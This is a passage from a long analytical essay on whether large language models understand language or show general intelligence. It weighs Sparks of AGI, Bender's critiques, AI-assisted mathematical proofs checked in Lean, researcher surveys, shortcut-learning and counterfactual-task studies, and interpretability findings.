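*Sparks of AGI* reports these failures openly and allows for them by calling the system "incomplete". That word could excuse almost any failure, because the paper does not specify how much of the list a system must have before "early AGI" becomes the right description. A later paper, *A Definition of AGI*, is more exact. It compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Readers could still disagree about whether 27% is a spark or a clear fail, and different weights would give a different score. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange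 Intelligence* questions whether any single number can capture general intelligence. It argues that an obvious blunder, such as the misplaced McDonald's, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that excellent results on one kind of task, such as the top score on the Amazon interview, do not establish broad ability.

Bubeck knew that demonstrations could not explain where the abilities came from. He compared studying GPT-4 to staring at a waterfall to work out why water freezes, and said the field needed small experiments with pure water. In one such experiment, researchers in his laboratory trained one network only on systems of equations with three variables, and a second on the same equations plus Wikipedia. The first failed on systems with four or five variables, while the second solved them. Bubeck thought this suggested that varied data push a network towards more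 general methods, and he suspected that GPT-4's huge training set had done the same. The experiment can support that idea in a way the unicorn drawing cannot, because the researchers knew what each network was trained on.

### Bender and Hanna's reading

In April 2023 Bender and Hanna discussed *Sparks* on their podcast for a general audience. They didn't mention the unicorn or the eggs, and Bender had not read the whole paper. She called it failed science because its tests lacked construct validity. Her complaint applies to the new tasks as well as the exams. Bubeck had good reasons to think that job interviews assume a human candidate, but he offered no comparable study of what egg-stacking measures in a machine.

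They spent longer on the definition. Bender traced its citation to an editorial by the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal during the row over *The Bell Curve*, Charles Murray's book on IQ and social class. Bender hoped to find psychologists distancing themselves from the book, but the 52 signatories defended IQ tests as unbiased and stated that Black and Hispanic Americans' scores average somewhat lower than those of white Americans. She called this "flat out racism". She also objected to the broader idea that intelligence is a single quantity that people can use to rank each other and then computers.

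The definition was a careless choice for a paper that needed readers to trust its idea of general intelligence. Its origin does not affect whether GPT-4 can find a unicorn's head, though, and Bubeck and colleagues could have taken a similar list of abilities from elsewhere. Bender's remark about IQ tests is a more serious problem for the method. She argued that such a test partly measures how comfortable a child is with the way white middle-class families talk. If familiarity with the setting can raise a child's score, it could also raise the score of a model trained on vast amounts of exam preparation material. This version of the construct validity objection is specific and testable.

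Other critics could not repeat the demonstrations because they had no access to the model. The New York Times reported that the researchers had used an early GPT-4 and that, according to Microsoft, the public version was less powerful. Microsoft could therefore attribute the public version's failures to that difference. Chadwick, by contrast, had been able to visit Pettersson's laboratory and work the equipment. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused big companies of turning research papers into public relations pitches, and noted that the researchers had called their own approach subjective and informal. Bubeck and Lee said they chose the word "sparks" to capture other researchers' imagination.

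### The 2025 debate

Bubeck had moved to OpenAI by the time he and Bender met on stage on 25 March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum, Bender called machine understanding an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and said nobody should hide the data needed to check it. Without that data, she argued, sensible output shows only how closely a system models its training text. Her demand is reasonable and addresses the weakest point in the unicorn argument, but the company selling the model holds the data and so controls whether anyone can meet her standard.

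Bubeck relied on probing a system in conversation, as he had in 2023, but he also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something instead of whether the chatbot understood it. That question is easier to answer but much less interesting, since a good textbook also helps people understand things. He closed by saying that the models are both parrot and spark, that understanding is a continuum, and that the balance is shifting. This position is milder than the one he took after seeing the unicorn. It would be more useful if he had named a way to measure the balance.

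In the 2023 interview, he said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that no one knew how to prove, and that once a system could, there would be "just no ambiguity".

### Ten Erdős problems

The first widely publicised claim of this kind about a list of open problems was wrong. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten of these problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed him. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult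 math problems?* (2025). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Weil assumed that the answers did not already exist, as Bubeck had assumed about TikZ unicorns. Somebody could check Weil's assumption, and it was false. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, concluded that GPT-5 had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That undersells the result a little, because Bloom had missed those papers himself and was glad to learn of them once somebody had matched them to his list. But finding them was no evidence of a spark by Bubeck's own standard, since he had said in 2023 that search engines answer hard questions and nobody calls them intelligent.

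### Proofs that a computer can check

A year later the answers really were new. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. In early December djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. A few years earlier, people had mocked the leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

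Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a small program called a kernel checks every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein ran his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

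Several doubts about the unicorn drawing don't apply to this proof. Claude could not have copied it, because mathematicians had been looking for one since the nineteenth century. The Eliza effect has no influence on a kernel, which accepts or rejects each step. Selective reporting matters less, since one valid proof proves the theorem no matter how many attempts failed. People can also check the result without access to Claude, and dozens have done so by compiling the code themselves.

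It is less clear how much the model contributed to the achievement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's account that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude with expert knowledge, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do alone, even though nearly all the theorems are less famous.

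The proofs do recombine existing mathematics to some extent, as a defender of the parrot description might point out. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. He also remarked that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again, so recombination cannot distinguish a parrot from a mathematician.

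The proofs do not show that a model grasps anyone's communicative intent, which is what Bender and Koller meant by understanding. A Lean kernel works purely on form. It can certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any link between its symbols and numbers. People supply that link when they confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Four days after OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for the results with complete Lean proofs. Bender could therefore accept every theorem and keep her thesis. But "without reference to meaning" would then describe some of the hardest intellectual work, and the phrase would no longer suggest that a system is limited.

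In 2023 Bubeck imagined almost this exact event, a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could follow, and wondered whether it would satisfy anyone. By the 2025 debate he was predicting that people would not accept such breakthroughs until they fully understood them. But the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence within a day, while Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Bubeck was right that a new theorem would undoubtedly be new knowledge, though that does not establish general intelligence, which covers many fields besides mathematics.

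According to Torres, the blogger and computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the proof under the headline "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The proof is hard to reconcile with Bender's remark, reported by The Student Life, that correct output is correct "just by chance". If each of the 17 million lines independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. Nobody had to rely on such luck, because Lean reports errors and Alpöge and Claude could fix them. But a checker can only reject bad steps, and in the October results the model had to propose good ones far more often than chance would.

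The remark makes more sense where Bender first made it. In the slides for her lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), it appears under the heading that chatbots are a poor replacement for search. She worries there about people who take an answer as given, and argues that a chatbot that is right 95% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, presumably because users stop checking. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time is not right "by chance", but her worry applies to mathematics too. OpenAI's October release had complete Lean proofs for only 42% of its results. Within four days, three of the proofs were found inadequate and withdrawn, and a reader without a checker or years of training would have had little hope of identifying them.

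## Surveys and controlled tests of understanding

No program can certify understanding the way Lean can certify a proof, so researchers have had to poll one another or design tests that a system without understanding ought to fail. Mitchell and Krakauer's 2023 survey covers both approaches.

Mitchell and Krakauer quote several people who believe that LLMs understand language, without naming them in the text. According to their preprint's reference list, three of the quotations come from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. After talking to the company's LaMDA chatbot, he wrote that systems like it understand many concepts "in a very real sense", and he accused doubters of "AI denialism". Piantadosi and Hill, who theorize that meaning comes from relations between concepts, are in the same camp.

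The other camp includes Bender and her co-authors, Jacob Browning, and Yann LeCun. Browning and LeCun wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this side with the word "tickle". A model can use the word correctly but has never felt a tickle, and on this view understanding the word means connecting it to the sensation. The camps overlap more than the quotations suggest, because someone could agree with Browning and LeCun about text and still expect a model with cameras and a body to understand.

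Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the dispute to three questions:

1. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in these systems at all, because they link words only to other words and never to experience?
2. Do the models form something like human concepts, and do larger models form better ones?
3. If they form no concepts, could correlations on such a scale do the same work, or amount to a new, nonhuman kind of understanding?

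Researchers can look for concepts inside a network and check whether the correlations it has learned still hold when circumstances change. No experiment can settle whether the word "understanding" applies, which is the kind of question the octopus argument addresses.

### What researchers believe

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled language-processing researchers for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). One item asked whether some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Of 480 people, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 4.5 points, so either side could have had the majority among researchers as a whole. Mitchell and Krakauer cite the poll to show how divided the field was.

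The survey statement is easy to agree with because it allows any model, any amount of data and any nontrivial sense of understanding. A researcher who thought GPT-3 was a stochastic parrot could still have agreed. The 49% who disagreed took the bolder position, since they ruled out understanding even on those broad terms.

Later polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion has changed. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) asked philosophers and computer scientists whether LLMs "know" things.

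| Respondents | Know now: yes | Know now: no | Could in theory: yes | Could in theory: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 11% | 54% | 24% | 33% |
| Computer scientists | 34% | 31% | 55% | 21% |

Both groups were judging the same technology, but philosophers may have a stricter standard for the word "know". Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers from several fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, and 29% considered current systems intelligent. Only 16.2% saw building intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and they were more likely to consider current systems intelligent. Their hopes may have influenced their judgement, or they may have chosen the goal because they already saw progress. All three polls predate the mathematical results of 2026.

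Experiments on ordinary readers show more directly that beliefs about who wrote a text can change how it comes across. Rubin and colleagues' *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, who described emotional situations and received replies. A language model wrote the replies, but the researchers labelled some as human and others as AI. Participants rated the replies labelled human as more empathic and supportive. Their ratings fell when they suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI.

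This is the reverse of the Eliza effect, because the AI label made people give the text less credit. The experiment is limited as evidence about understanding, because the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring, and it is reasonable to value a stranger's sympathy partly for the effort behind it. Bender and Bubeck also knew that a machine had written the text they were arguing about, so a label cannot explain their disagreement. But if a label can change how readers respond to a text, a settled theory about language models probably can too.

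### Are human concepts compact?

Mitchell and Krakauer bring to the survey their own premise that human understanding rests on concepts, which they define as compressed mental models of cause and effect. These models have few parts and need little data. Their example is astronomy, which moved from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's short account of why planets move as they do. They contrast such concepts with the enormous statistical models that LLMs learn.

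Astronomy is a favorable case for defining understanding as having a compact causal theory. Most people understand "dog" or "promise" without anything like Newton's laws for them, and Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what concepts are. The tickle example sets a different standard, because it requires a sensation that a causal theory of tickling would not supply. Understanding an orbit requires no such sensation, so a model could meet one standard and fail the other.

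Compression also discards useful detail. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) gives the example of someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking loudly near a playground and remembers "big scary dog near kids". The short version is easier to reason with, but it omits the breed and color, which someone looking for a lost Labrador would need.

The size of a network does not show whether it has formed compact concepts, either. People may store a simple rule in a large brain. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe grokking, an effect a researcher discovered after leaving a training run going over a holiday. The network had seemed mostly to memorise its examples, but much later it suddenly began to solve new ones. When this happens, the network's internal complexity usually falls, as if a short method had replaced a long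 list of answers. Training on prediction can therefore produce the kind of compression that Mitchell and Krakauer associate with people, though it doesn't always.

### BERT and the word "not"

Their example of a controlled test comes from Niven and Kao's *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). The task gives a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the system must pick the statement that makes the reason support the claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, while people without training in the task averaged 79.8%. A reader who took the benchmark's name, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, at face value could conclude that BERT followed arguments almost as well as those people did.

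Niven and Kao found another explanation. The correct statement contained "not" more often than the wrong one. In 64% of items, exactly one of the two statements had the word, and choosing that statement gave the right answer 61% of the time. Other common words were also clues. When the researchers hid the claim and the reason, so that BERT had no argument to follow, its best run still reached 71% accuracy.

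Niven and Kao then balanced the hints. In one original item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct addition is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Niven and Kao added a copy in which the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, which makes the second addition correct. A system that always picks the addition containing "not" gets one item right and the other wrong. On the balanced set, BERT averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

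Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means succeeding through accidental cues in the data instead of the ability the test was meant to measure. Someone who took the first score as evidence of understanding should have expected BERT to handle the reversed claims, while a sceptic would have expected the collapse. In the earlier numerical example, Anna should now lower her likelihood ratio for the 77% to about 1, because a system that ignores the argument can score nearly as well.

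The result is much weaker evidence about language models in general. Niven and Kao trained BERT on only 1,210 arguments, and the cue was present in that data. They concluded that it had "learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is fair for BERT after that training. But they also called it a very strong learner, because it had learned when to ignore "not". A larger model with better training might have learned to comprehend the arguments.

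Mitchell and Krakauer go further by suggesting that any test might contain correlations subtle enough for a huge model to pass without humanlike understanding. That is possible, but if it is used as a reply to every result, no score could count against it. Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test" has the same fault. Niven and Kao did better because they identified a specific shortcut and removed it.

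### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A more general way to remove shortcuts is to change the rules of a task while keeping the method the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with eleven tasks, including addition. In base nine, digits carry at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 16 is 44 rather than 43. GPT-4 should fail almost completely in base nine if it had only memorized familiar sums, but should do about as well as in base ten if it had a general method for adding.

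| GPT-4 on two-digit addition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Working step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, after 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

The results fit neither prediction well. GPT-4 usually knew what base 9 was, since it could name the next number 90% of the time, but it got only 23.4% of the sums right when it answered directly. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are further from 10 but which programmers write about far more often. This looks like the effect of familiar text. But 23.4% is also far more than guessing would achieve, and GPT-4 reached 88.4% with sixteen examples, which cover only a tiny share of the possible sums. It could hardly have done that unless it already had much of a general method.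 Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist on a continuum.

Wu and colleagues did not test people, who might also make mistakes if they had to answer in base nine without paper. They suppose that people would manage with enough time, which is plausible, but without human results the comparison is one-sided.

They also asked GPT-4 to draw objects upside down or on their side without using a built-in rotation command. The house and the penguin often stayed upright, and the unicorn was barely recognisable. The horn experiment in *Sparks* was easier in this respect, because it only required mirroring the unicorn, and ordinary drawings show animals facing both ways.

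These results describe the GPT-4 of March 2023. Small models still had the same weakness two years later: in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the rules were changed. Researchers now test leading models on harder questions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six of them to work out the long-range consequences of imaginary premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first and second, but all six were far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical premises than on others. Such answers are harder to mark than sums, since a premise can have many reasonable consequences. Base-nine addition, however, has probably stopped being a useful test, since the models behind the 2026 proofs can presumably carry at nine.

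### Likely and unlikely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues used the training process to predict what errors a language model should make. They predicted that a system trained to guess the next word would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. Their tests bore this out, and because they made the prediction beforehand, the result is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to the errors afterwards would have been.

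One task is decoding a shift cipher, which moves every letter a set number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". The procedure is equally easy whatever the message, but the early models decoded likely sentences much better than unlikely ones, as predicted.

OpenAI then trained its o1 model specifically to reason. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect of probability shrank on some tasks and survived on others. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. But it scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare task that had troubled earlier models. It scored 100% with first letters, though it wrote far more intermediate text when using second letters.

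A sceptic can cite these numbers as evidence that o1 still leans towards probable text when it should be following a rule. An enthusiast can reply that a system that only produced probable text would not decode nearly half of the least likely messages. People also use expectations when they decode a message by hand, and notice a mistake more easily when the result should be sensible English. McCoy and colleagues attribute both o1's strength and its bias to what its developers trained it to do, and write that any "sparks of AGI" still come with "embers of autoregression".

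Familiarity still affected GPT-5, a much newer model. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), it needed more text to work through small programs in an unusual notation than in the standard one, and its final accuracy was lower even when it was allowed to write more.

### Right answers from the wrong rules

Mitchell's group tried to test for concepts with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules involve simple ideas such as "inside" or "above". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than people, which fit the sceptics' view.

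Two years later OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1% on text versions of the puzzles, and people scored 73% on the pictures. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, also asked for the rule behind each answer. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours, sorted them by code number and took the second smallest, which happened to be the same colour.

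This supports Mitchell's worry that a score can hide a shortcut, but the comparison with people isn't quite fair. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, which naturally favored numerical patterns, and Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested people on that version. About a fifth of the rules people gave for correct answers also couldn't be classified. When the models received pictures, their scores instead understated their grasp of the rules. With programming tools available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%.

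In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Someone who has found a puzzle's rule should get all ten right, apart from slips. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. They tested only models that anyone can download, not the leading commercial systems.

They also trained a tiny network, with 18 million parameters, on the puzzles alone, without any language. Given 24 examples per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 58% of the puzzles. None of the language models did as well, but they had only three examples per puzzle. A system can therefore score well on these puzzles without understanding language, and the number of examples it needs may be more revealing than its score.

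### Tracing the steps inside a model

A model's answers are often consistent with both readings, so researchers have begun to examine the computation that produces them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their own company, Anthropic. They prompted it with "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

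The researchers built a simplified copy of the network whose parts, called features, often correspond to recognisable ideas. In the copy, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and its answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step inference through Texas.

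A rhyming couplet gave a similar result. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the next line, and changing those features changed how that line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that large models plan implicitly, and this is good evidence that one such model sometimes does.

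"Haphazardly stitching together" word sequences describes neither case well. If the model did only that, we would not expect a swap in the middle of its computation to produce the correct capital of another state. The experiment challenges Bender and Koller's thesis less, because a feature for Texas could have come entirely from relations between words, and the experiment does not involve anyone's communicative intent.

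The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their examples show that such mechanisms exist in one model, but not how often the model uses them. Mondorf and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks with a weaker method. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to produce similar internal states in Qwen3.5-27B, even when the grids looked different. These states were grouped more closely by operation than by ideas like "inside" and "outside". Nobody has yet altered them to see whether the model's answers change, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas.

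Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding: having a concept, connecting concepts into facts about the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They argue that LLMs have internal structures suited to all three, alongside cruder rules of thumb. Their answer to Mitchell and Krakauer's question about concepts is therefore a qualified yes. *Beyond World Models* (2025) objects that even an accurate internal model of the world falls short of human understanding. It starts from a network trained on the board game Othello that had learned to keep track of the board. Both papers accept that a network can represent the board or the state of Texas, but they disagree about how much more it needs to count as understanding.
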